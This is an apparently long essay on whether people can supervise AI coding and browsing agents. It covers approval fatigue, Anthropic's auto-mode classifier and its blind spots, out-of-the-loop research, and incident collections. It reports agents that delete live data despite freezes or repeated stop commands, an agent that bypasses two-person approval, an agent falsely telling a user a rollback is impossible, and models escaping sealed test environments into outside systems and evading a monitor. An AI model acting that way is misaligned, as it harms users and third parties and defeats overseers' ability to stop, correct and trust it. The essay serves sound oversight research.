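Approval prompts are supposed to solve part of this problem by making the user look at each risky action before it happens. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93% of these prompts, and describes an "approval fatigue" in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

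A high approval rate does not prove inattention. If one command in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect supervisor will approve 99% of commands, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine ones. But other figures make inattention more likely. About 62% of users had at least once turned off the prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the text instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

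Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to find out what people would do with a dangerous command. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, knowing they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers blocked it 143 times (13.6%). The classifier behind the automatic mode, a model that reviews actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

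Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table suggests that keeping a person to catch what the classifier misses would help little. Of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, testers blocked six, or about 5%. They would have blocked about 17 if they had done as well on these as on the rest. The commands that were hard for the classifier were apparently hard for people too, a shared blind spot like the one Eckhardt and Lee described for backup software. Together, testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

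Testers also got worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of early dangerous commands but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change. This fits the laboratory work on declining attention, although people who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve them from the start.

Anthropic published these figures to justify its plan to make the automatic mode the default for most of its subscribers, and it chose the dangerous command, the setting and the comparison. The testers were working on somebody else's code in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a founder with a live database and might have been more careful with their own projects. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. Even if people working on their own projects blocked the command three times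 as often, they would stop it only about 41% of the time.

Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was as severe as damaging a live system. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

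### Handing the watch to a classifier

A monitor that does not tire could replace people who stop reading prompts, and it was clearly better at catching the dangers in Anthropic's test. But its catch rate, like the testers', was measured on dangers that somebody had thought of. Somebody wrote the dangerous command that the testers saw, and Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed the attacks on which the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic never had access to some of those attacks, which makes the improvement more convincing, but it warns against taking 7% as the miss rate in real use.

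The closest thing to a test on unscripted failures is older and smaller. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which Claude had actually tried to do something dangerous that went beyond its instructions, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate for failures of this kind could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the 17% doesn't measure how often the classifier misses failures that people don't notice.

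In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorized the action. For instance, a user who asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change had not agreed to a command that overwrites the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

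There is a decent answer to the objection, because the classifier does more than compare commands with a list. It is instructed to consider what an action would really do, and to treat anything the agent decides on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Rules this general can catch a failure nobody has described. In one example from Anthropic, an internal user asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to get a role with full administrative control, and the classifier stopped it. The PocketOS deletion, in which an agent used a token it had come across to destroy something irreversibly, also looks like an action these rules would block. These cases were picked after the fact, though, and nobody has measured how often the general rules catch failures that their authors had not imagined.

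The classifier cannot detect some other failures. As Anthropic first described it, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not their output. This keeps hostile text on a web page from influencing it, but a command to clear a test folder would look harmless even if the folder contained pointers to live files, as in the alleged deletion of 48,218 files.

The classifier also does not review most of the agent's code. Edits to files inside the project skip it, on the grounds that the user can inspect them later. The classifier would therefore not check the function that ignored refunds, and a human reviewer would have to find the defect, as the 36 programmers had to. Such a monitor can take over the prompts, but it does not catch silent defects in the work itself.

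If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic also still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when the work involves high-stakes changes to live systems. In an earlier post, Anthropic conceded that the automatic mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, but few users seem to stay that careful for more than a few prompts at a time.

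Users may supervise other decisions more closely. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections must reflect the user's preferences rather than failures caught, and a plan cannot show a defect that the agent has yet to introduce. But users do seem to read plans, which come less often than permission requests and concern something they care about.

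## Understanding the failure and taking over the task

Supervisors who notice a failure can still get stuck working out what it is and what to do about it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 employees of a large technology company an AI agent that browses the web. One task was to find out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they went four times a year. In six of the 12 attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer. Ticket prices also changed from day to day, and the three people who noticed that each wanted to deal with it differently.

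A wrong aquarium price does little damage, but an operator whose plant is losing pressure faces the same two questions with much less time to answer them.

### Out of the loop

At this point the supervisor needs situation awareness, which psychologists define as perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together and foreseeing what will happen next. A control-room operator has it if they know that a valve is stuck open, that this is why the pressure is falling, and roughly how long the plant can stand it. People tend to lose this awareness, and may lose some of their skill, when they watch a machine do a task instead of doing it themselves. They are then slower or worse at the task when they have to take it back. Psychologists call this the out-of-the-loop effect, and experimenters can use it to measure the problem Bainbridge worried about in operators who only watch.

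In a 1995 experiment, an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, helped people make decisions in a navigation task and then failed. People who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide without it. How much control they had kept before the failure mattered a good deal. The experimenters thought the most likely cause was that people in control work through the information, while people who only watch receive it passively. If so, someone could watch the screen for a whole session and still have a poor grasp of what the system was doing, because they never had to use what they saw.

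In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had 56 engineering students look after a space capsule's simulated life-support system, which developed faults such as leaking or blocked valves. One group diagnosed and managed the faults by hand. A second had an aid that diagnosed each fault, a third had an aid that also listed the right actions, and a fourth had one that carried out the actions itself once the student confirmed them. The aids improved performance and made the work feel lighter, but students who had used the most automated aid had trouble when they had to go back to working by hand.

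Students also accepted wrong diagnoses, and the amount of automation made no clear difference to how often they did. In earlier similar experiments, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of them had not checked it properly. People who had never seen the aid fail were more inclined to skip the checks. Similarly, in a second experiment in the 2012 paper, one failure changed people's behaviour more than a run of successes did.

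That experiment also suggested that people follow bad advice in three ways. Some don't check it, some check it but discount what they find, and some look straight at the contradictory information without taking it in. Because of this third group, where people look can be a misleading measure of how well they supervise. Looking without taking in the information may also explain why a few of the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* missed a defect when the evidence was in front of them.

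### The higher the tree, the harder the fall

An automatic system can gather information, analyse it, choose an action and carry it out. Its degree of automation rises as it covers more of these stages and leaves less to the person at each one. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the general rule that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance and cuts workload, but worsens performance when the automation fails, because people have lost awareness of the situation. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that higher trees fall harder.

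Several of the same researchers had tested the rule in 2014 by pooling 18 experiments. Within each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and the outcomes by how good they were, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. A score of +1 means the rankings are identical and −1 means they are opposite. The average was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation had failed completely and people had to do the task by hand. Of the nine experiments that measured performance after a failure, five had the predicted result, three showed practically no relationship and one had the opposite result.

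The researchers thought the critical step was the one from analysing information to choosing the action. Six experiments varied the automation across that step, but only two of them measured performance after a breakdown, and Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch ran both with students. The score after a breakdown was −0.90, which is thin support for the claim, though the step may well be the critical one. The researchers advised designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever taking over matters. Even so, the figure ought to worry users of coding agents, who hand over both the choice and the execution and at most confirm actions the agent has picked.

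### Nuclear crews in a simulator

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that any of this applied to professionals. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and one of those four had military personnel doing work outside their expertise. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured what happened after a breakdown, and it scored zero.

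Jamieson and Skraaning then reported their own experiment in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. A computerised procedure system either left the work to the crew or took over some of it, to one of three degrees. During the procedures, a relief valve failed to close. Crews handled the failure about equally well at every degree of automation. Their awareness was higher when the system did more, which is the opposite of what the lumberjack rule predicts.

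Wickens and colleagues replied with a list of objections, most of them good. They pointed out that the valve had failed but the procedure system still worked, so more help from it might well have been an advantage to the crews. One of the fifteen commentators on the pair's 2024 paper, who otherwise mostly sided with Wickens, rejected this point because many real automation failures look like the stuck valve. Both kinds of failure happen, but Wickens and colleagues have the stronger argument on whether people can recover from an AI system's own mistakes, because the experiment never included one.

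The measure of awareness is even weaker. Jamieson and Skraaning asked operators to rate how important various readings were, but an operator can know that a valve's state matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The crews also answered at the end of each scenario, after they'd had time to work out what was going on. When asked directly, operators did report feeling more out of the loop with more automation.

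The study had only eight crews, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect on how they handled the failure. In a simple comparison of two conditions, a sample that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is larger than its typical variation from crew to crew. Every scenario also involved a valve that stayed open, so crews probably expected trouble after the first scenario. The small sample is less likely to explain the rise in awareness, which was large, so the argument against that result has to be that the measure of awareness is doubtful.

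The commentator also argued that the effect obviously happens to professionals, citing a review of 26 aviation accidents and incidents involving automation that attributed 58% of them to poor awareness or crews who were out of the loop. The review does show that the effect can happen, but it leaves out flights on which crews took over without difficulty, so it cannot show that more automation makes a successful takeover less likely.

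Better evidence about professionals comes from an experiment that Manzey and colleagues describe, in which Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots a decision aid for ice on the wings or tail. Pilots made the correct decision more often with the aid than without it when it was right, but less often when it was wrong, mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Their performance suffered more when the aid recommended an action as well as naming the problem. These results fit the lumberjack hypothesis, but the experiment tested responses to bad advice while the pilots were flying the aircraft throughout, so it provides little evidence about taking over after a breakdown.

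Nobody in the dispute denies that automation helps while it works. There is fairly good evidence that novices do worse when a highly automated system stops, but the evidence about trained crews is inconclusive. Most users of coding agents fall between these groups. Many of them know the task, as the crews do, but like the novices they have had no training in taking over from the agent. They also often have other work to do at the same time, which tends to make the drop in performance more apparent.

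### Reading the plan instead of the work

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 developers in the summer of 2025, most of whom had at least seven years of programming experience. The developers put much of their effort into setting limits on what the agent could do, breaking the work into small pieces and negotiating a plan with it before it started. They rarely watched it work. Those who did catch trouble midway tended to rely on rough cues, such as a run taking unusually long.

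Afterwards they took shortcuts in reviewing the result. Several assumed the agent had followed its plan. One, who read the plan and looked at the end product, said, "I don't care what it does in between." Others took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's explanation to see whether it made sense. Some trusted the agent when the work was unfamiliar to them. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

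Dhanorkar and colleagues defend these habits as necessary because there is more material than anybody can read, which seems right for routine work. A plan is short, in plain language and easy to correct early. It is less helpful after a failure, because it describes what the agent intended, and the failure may lie where the agent departed from it. Nobody had asked the PocketOS agent to delete a volume, so a plan approved beforehand would probably not have mentioned the deletion. Somebody who knows only the plan may not know what the agent did, much as an operator may know which valves matter but not which are open.

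Developers also found it hard to take over. One who tried to put a straying agent back on course found that it did not recover, and so would stop it, rewrite the instructions and begin again. Restarting works well if the agent has done nothing that needs undoing. Another developer spent "quite a bit of time" on something as small as a font size, because they first had to understand the code the agent had written. Each time an agent fixed one thing, developers felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else.

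These accounts are self-reported and don't include a count of the failures people missed. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked for the same company as the interviewers. The interviewees gave their agents fairly small tasks, so it was reasonable not to watch the agents. Not everyone took shortcuts. One developer read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system, because colleagues would rely on the developer knowing exactly how it worked.

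### Finding the error in the record

An agent usually leaves a record of its steps, with explanations and screenshots, that a supervisor can in principle use to find out what went wrong. Participants in the aquarium study found this record long, repetitive and hard to return to. One of them ordered a pizza through the agent and ended up with garlic puffs and fries as well. The record listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but there were two.

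In a second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three ways of condensing the record, again with 12 people. People recognised the agent's wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text that cited its evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each design came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People's written comments on their mistakes are more informative. They had often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's procedure looked reasonable, much as they might have done it themselves, and a procedure can look reasonable even when one step was badly executed.

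The researchers then built a display around the list of requirements and assumptions, with each item linked to the relevant part of the record. They compared it with the standard record in a test with 12 new people, who each judged two right and two wrong answers with each version. Overall accuracy was 73% with the standard record and 77% with the new display.

| | Standard record | New display |
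|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) after accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display did not help people catch any more wrong answers, but those who recognised one took about 230 seconds instead of 271. It also made people more confident when they were mistaken, possibly because it put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's record listed as met. The researchers deliberately kept those ticks even where the record was false, as a real display built on that record would.

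With 24 wrong answers per version, the study could have missed a modest improvement. But the conditions made errors easier to catch than they would be in everyday life. Participants knew their job was to judge the answer, half of the answers were wrong, and they could use the web, so many redid the task. Several said they wouldn't normally go to that trouble, and a supervisor who has to redo the work to check it saves no effort by delegating it.

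The usual remedy for the out-of-the-loop effect is transparency, meaning displays that help people see what the system is doing. NASA slides on automation recommend it, and a number of experiments with simpler automation support the advice. An agent's record is already transparent in the sense that it contains nearly everything the agent did, but participants could not easily see what the agent had left out, such as a page it never scrolled down or a better source it never opened. In the aquarium task, only two people realised that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State. One happened to be watching at the right moment, and the agent had asked the other about it.

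### Whether supervising wears down the supervisor

Mitchell and colleagues draw a bleaker conclusion, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who hand their work to agents get less practice at it and think less critically, so they become worse at judging what the agents do and approve more of it with less scrutiny. Developers often use approval as a signal when they train and evaluate models, so a weary supervisor's approvals count as evidence of good work. Models may then drift towards confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make it even easier to approve without thinking.

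Supervisors can get worse at their work in several ways, some better supported by evidence than others. Tiredness is the best documented. Anthropic's testers, for instance, blocked far fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on. But a supervisor who is tired by the end of a session has not lost any ability and may be fine the next morning.

Distance from the work also has decent support, from the developer with the font size and similar cases. It comes from not having written the code. Another interviewed developer remarked that reading somebody else's code is always slower, like reading somebody else's handwriting. Agents make this happen far more often because they write so much code, but that does not show that the reader's skill has declined.

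The claim that skill itself declines is the most important part of the argument, and it has the least evidence for agents. The obvious test would measure people's unaided work before and after some months of supervising agents, and compare the results with those of similar people who kept working by hand. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper has no new data and draws on research into other uses of AI. It cites reports of lost skill and worse pattern recognition among people who rely on automated help, and a study of essay writers that found weaker brain connectivity in those who used a language model. Writing an essay with a chatbot is quite different from supervising an agent. The evidence about agents is mainly developers' own reports, including one from a developer who called the work "stultifying", and the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues. Passi is an author of both the position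 paper and the interview study, so the interviews are not quite independent support.

The loop through training is even more speculative. The paper presents it as a potential loop and argues for it by analogy with flattery, which models appear to learn from people who reward it.

It is still reasonable to worry that supervising agents erodes programming skill. The advanced programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed far more of the silent defects than the beginners did, so supervisors who lose skill could miss many more failures.

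Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search engine results. They answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes a long series of actions that the user is supposed to authorise as they happen. This difference is a good reason to expect adapting to be harder, but a weak reason to think people won't manage it. The students who grew warier after seeing a decision aid fail suggest that people can adapt, provided the failures are visible.

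They think better tools alone will not be enough, and the results with the new display support this. They want people who supervise agents to keep doing the underlying task regularly without AI, and to write down their own judgement before seeing the agent's. Regular practice is close to what Bainbridge recommended for plant operators, and it assumes that supervisors already have the skill. Newcomers who learn a trade with agents from the start may never acquire it, and a before-and-after test would not detect this because they would have no skill to lose.

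## Stopping the system in time and undoing the harm

Some failures happen too fast for even a skilled supervisor to intervene. Recovery is possible only if the time required is shorter than the time available, a comparison that nuclear safety rules make explicit. The available time runs from the first sign of a failure to when the harm becomes irreversible. The required time is how long the supervisor takes to notice the sign, decide what to do and do it, plus how long the system takes to stop.

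The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and the alleged deletion of 48,218 files took 103 seconds. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who recognised a browsing agent's wrong answer needed about four minutes. Programmers who recognised a silent defect in *Looks Fine to Me* spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task. Both groups were examining finished work, so these aren't reaction times. Somebody who sees an obviously disastrous command can presumably press a key within seconds. But a supervisor who has to investigate first has no chance of stopping a nine-second deletion, and very little chance of stopping one that takes 103 seconds.

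The time a supervisor needs and the time available both vary, so comparing averages can mislead. Suppose a supervisor needs one minute half the time and nine minutes the other half. The average is five minutes, so a six-minute window looks sufficient, but the supervisor would be too late half the time. Recovery credit should depend on how often the time needed is within the time available.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

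Even with more time to intervene, supervisors may not stop a system before it does serious harm. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. When the market opened at 9:30, an old function on that server began sending large numbers of unintended orders.

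The first sign had come almost an hour and a half before Knight lost any money. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

After the market opened, Knight's losses grew by the minute, so there was no single deadline for stopping the system. If the losses had grown evenly, which is a simplification, Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, and stopping after ten minutes would have saved roughly $360 million. A late response can still prevent much of the harm when it builds up this way, but responding ten seconds into a nine-second deletion doesn't help unless somebody has a backup.

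Knight's staff made things worse in one attempt at a repair, when they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This set off the old function there too. The firm had no procedures to guide them, so they tried to diagnose the fault while the system went on trading. Forty-five minutes ought to be long enough to disconnect a server. When stopping is harmless, a supervisor can stop the system before understanding the failure, and a rule to do so removes diagnosis, the slowest part of the required time.

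### Counting the cases in which nobody could step in

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present the widest collection of such cases for AI agents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. They searched 3,754 entries in two public databases of AI incidents for known agent products, an "agentic" tag, or titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked each against its press reports and kept 695 in which a deployed agent had harmed somebody who used or encountered it.

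They use "agent" broadly, and many of their cases involve chatbots. Autonomy was low in 453 incidents, meaning the user took part at each step. It was high in the other 242, meaning the agent took the lead and acted on its own decisions while people delegated, approved or looked on. The researchers identified 12 kinds of breakdown between agents and people, and one incident can involve several. Four of these kinds are relevant to whether anyone could have recovered.

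| Breakdown | Low autonomy | High autonomy | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people | 114 | 38 | 152 |
| The failure was visible, but there was no real chance to stop it | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a human failed | 25 | 17 | 42 |
| Those affected could not undo or repair the harm | 22 | 20 | 42 |

The second row has the starkest contrast, with no timely chance to intervene in 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and about 1% of the others. Speed was sometimes the reason, as at PocketOS, one of the 54. In other cases nobody had set up a checkpoint. For example, a financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records without an approval step, and the firm's log recorded the export only after the data had left.

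Part of that contrast follows from how the categories are defined, since autonomy counts as high when people are not involved at every step. The incidents also date from 2016 to 2026, and the high-autonomy ones are mostly recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer products. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the differences in numbers.

The collection also can't show how often supervisors are too late. A user who stops an agent before it does damage seldom makes the news, and the researchers excluded candidates in which no actual failure or harm occurred. Press coverage favours severe outcomes, consumer products and stories in English. The researchers also checked 280 of the entries their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the collection, which suggests the search missed about 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter of the relevant ones in the two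 databases. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the list of breakdowns is more reliable than the counts.

### A stop that does not depend on the agent

In 25 of the 42 failed attempts to stop an agent or hand over control, the user was taking part at each step. In these cases, the agent most often continued or got worse despite the user's objections. For example, users of the companion chatbot Replika reported that it continued its sexual advances after they had rejected them.

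The high-autonomy cases are more troubling for the assumption that supervisors can recover, because some of the supervisors did everything right. A director of alignment at Meta watched an agent built on OpenClaw, an agent program, begin mass-deleting her Gmail inbox. She recognised the failure, had the authority to stop it, and repeatedly told the agent to stop from her phone. It kept deleting until she got to her computer and ended the process, by which time more than 200 emails were permanently lost.

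Her commands went through the same channel as her ordinary instructions, so they worked only if the agent followed them. Wang and colleagues found that people who regained control generally did so from outside, through a second device or an administrator. In one case, police entered a flat and unplugged a loud Amazon Alexa. A stop control should cut off the agent's access or its ability to run, whatever the agent is doing at the time.

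Limits set in advance have the same weakness if they are only instructions. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of a company founder, Jason Lemkin, despite an explicit freeze on changes. Lemkin found out afterward. By his account, the agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but when he tried one, it worked. A supervisor who relies on the agent to say whether the harm can be undone may give up on a recovery that is still possible.

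A control can also fail because the person with authority never gets to use it. In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, assigned the company's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a bug. Kiro deleted and recreated the environment it was working in, which took an AWS service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Such changes normally needed approval from two people, but the agent had inherited the engineer's elevated permissions and bypassed the requirement, so the second person was never asked. Amazon has blamed user error and misconfigured access, not the AI.

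### What deployment decides

Amazon's defence fits Wang and colleagues' main conclusion. They argue that what people can see, stop and undo depends critically on how the agent is deployed: how much it does between points of human involvement, whether any of those points comes before the consequential step, and whether the effect is reversible. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen and charged about $31 to his card. If the agent had only been able to report what it found, it could not have bought them.

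The argument is plausible, but the incidents alone can't establish it because they involve different products doing different jobs. Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, offers a better comparison. The same deletion could be undone if it was made through Railway's dashboard but not if it was made through its programming interface, regardless of the agent's abilities.

The choice of model still matters, but in the formula for expected harm a better model mainly lowers *f*, the rate of failures, while deployment has more influence on *h* and *r*. When Anthropic ran several models through the same simulated security exercise in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time.

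Wang and colleagues also doubt that lowering autonomy solves much, since all 12 breakdowns occur at both levels of autonomy. They seem too pessimistic about whether it would give users time to intervene, since only six of the 60 cases with no chance to intervene had a user involved at each step. But more involvement means more approval prompts, which people soon stop reading.

Reversibility gives supervisors more time without demanding more of their attention. Railway changed how it handles deletions made through its programming interface, which lengthened the window for intervening from nine seconds to 48 hours. But an action can be undone only if it leaves intact whatever is needed to reverse it. Google's Antigravity agent, asked to clear one project's cache, deleted a user's entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

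Other harms can't be undone with a backup. For example, a firm can't use one to take back 45,000 records that someone else now has. In another incident, an agent that was trying out a gym's booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore the person's place. The stranger had no dealings with the agent or its user, and so had no way to stop the agent.

### One power cut, many stopped cars

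In the cases so far, each supervisor had one failure to deal with. On December 20, 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and a number of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the streets. According to the account Waymo published a few days later, its software treats dark signals as four-way stops, and the cars got through more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm its choice, and the power cut produced so many of these requests at once that a backlog formed. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

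Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and afterwards said it was adapting them to the size of its current fleet. It also planned to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. The company chose to rely less on a human safeguard that had become part of the problem.

A team can seem to have plenty of staff until many cars need help at once. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each of 300 cars needs help 1% of the time, ten people answer requests, and each request takes a minute. If the cars need help independently of one another, about three need it at any moment, and more than ten need it only about 0.03% of the time. But if a single cause makes all 300 ask at once, the last car waits about half an hour.

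The ten workers are as alert and competent as before, and they would have excelled in a test that gave them one stalled car at a time. Anyone supervising many copies of one AI model faces the same problem, because the copies share their weaknesses and a single unusual input or broken service may make many of them fail at once. Stopping isn't necessarily safe either, since dozens of cars that stop to wait for help at the same time can block a city's streets.

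People who review alarms can also fall behind gradually. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automatic checks that search the company's model training environments for tasks that reward cheating. A person had to rule on each environment the checks flagged. By the spring of 2026, problems were arriving faster than the company could fix them, and in some cases reviewers had dismissed real ones as false alarms. Anthropic froze changes to these environments for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of them as faulty during the freeze. Freezing training environments gives people time to catch up, an option a company does not have with cars already on the road.

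### Failures that came to light months later

In the Anthropic incidents of 2026, the supervisors had plenty of time to intervene but did not know they needed to. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company responded by searching the records of 141,006 of its own past test runs for similar incidents. It began the search on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations, in tests that were supposed to have no internet connection.

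| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic noticed | When Anthropic told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 reached an outside party's system | January 2026 | August | By September 9 |
| Three other models reached three organisations' systems | From April | July 24 | From July 27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 |

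The earliest of the three July findings had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic reached two of the organisations at first, and neither had detected anything. The failures came to light through another company's admission, not through an alarm or a complaint from a victim.

Anthropic reported in September that the runs had each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A supervisor could have waited hours and still stepped in before the end. But the company generally reviewed only a sample of such records, automatically and after the fact, and monitored some of the high-risk tests live. Of the six premises, premise 5 may well have held while premise 2 failed.

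In one run, the model stopped on its own once it concluded that its target was real. But when Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points in the record, it usually carried on, so it could not be relied on to stop without a supervisor.

Even the July search, which relied on an AI agent to look through the records, missed a set of them. These came to light in August, when staff were gathering material for METR, an outside evaluation organisation, and they included the January incident, by then about seven months old. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that the model had accidentally made its task impossible and had tried eight times to exit, without success, before it looked for other ways to finish. No one who could have stopped the model was watching when those attempts failed.

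Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first automatic scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. A person spending one minute on each of those would need more than 17 years of nonstop work. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe, but that result depends on the accuracy of the scans, and the July scan had already missed one incident.

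Anthropic also took time to understand the incidents. In July it thought they were closer to operational failures, because the models had been told they had no internet access and kept describing what they found as a simulation. By September it had decided that the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that they were in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have taken their statements about their own beliefs at face value. Sealing a test environment fixes the operational failure but does not remove the bias from the model. Anthropic conceded that its testing before release had not anticipated the incidents.

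The police tip followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model's instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. After finding the tip, Anthropic took another nine days to tell the police, who called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

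Anthropic said that this case and the others it reported in October had minimal real-world impact. That is true of the tip only because it ended up as spam, for reasons officials did not explain. If it had got through, detectives would have had 81 days to follow up on an invented witness.

Since the July incidents, Anthropic has added a classifier to its tests that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Preventing the harm therefore no longer depends on how quickly that person responds. Bainbridge recommended essentially this approach for failures too fast for an operator to handle. When Anthropic tried its monitors on the three July incidents, the new live ones caught the behaviour reliably. But a monitor that reads records afterwards, including the models' written reasoning, missed the worst incident because that reasoning led it to classify the environment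 as simulated.

These tests, like those the company ran on its October cases, used failures it already knew about. That may be why it has not relied on monitors alone. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* reports that the company has restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable.

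## Cases in which people did recover

Most of the failures described so far ended badly or were discovered late, but people sometimes recover from a failure that nobody prepared them for. The best-documented case is an airliner that lost all normal means of steering.

### United Airlines flight 232

On July 19, 1989, a United Airlines DC-10 was cruising at 37,000 feet, a little over an hour out of Denver, when a fan disk in its tail engine broke apart. Three independent hydraulic systems power a DC-10's control surfaces, and the aircraft can fly on any one of them. The breakup disabled all three, and there was no manual backup. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash that followed. According to its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990), the manufacturer, the regulator and the airline had all considered a total loss of hydraulic control so unlikely that they saw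 no need for a procedure to handle it.

The hydraulic gauges read zero and the aircraft began a descending right turn. When the captain reduced thrust on the left engine, the wings started to level, and the crew flew the rest of the way using only engine thrust. They turned the aircraft with uneven thrust and made it climb or descend by adding or cutting power. But the nose rose and fell in a cycle of about a minute, and a change of thrust could take 20 to 40 seconds to have its full effect. An off-duty United pilot who trained other DC-10 crews was travelling in first class and offered to help. He worked the two remaining throttles, one in each hand. The crew also radioed United's maintenance staff, who could not tell them anything new.

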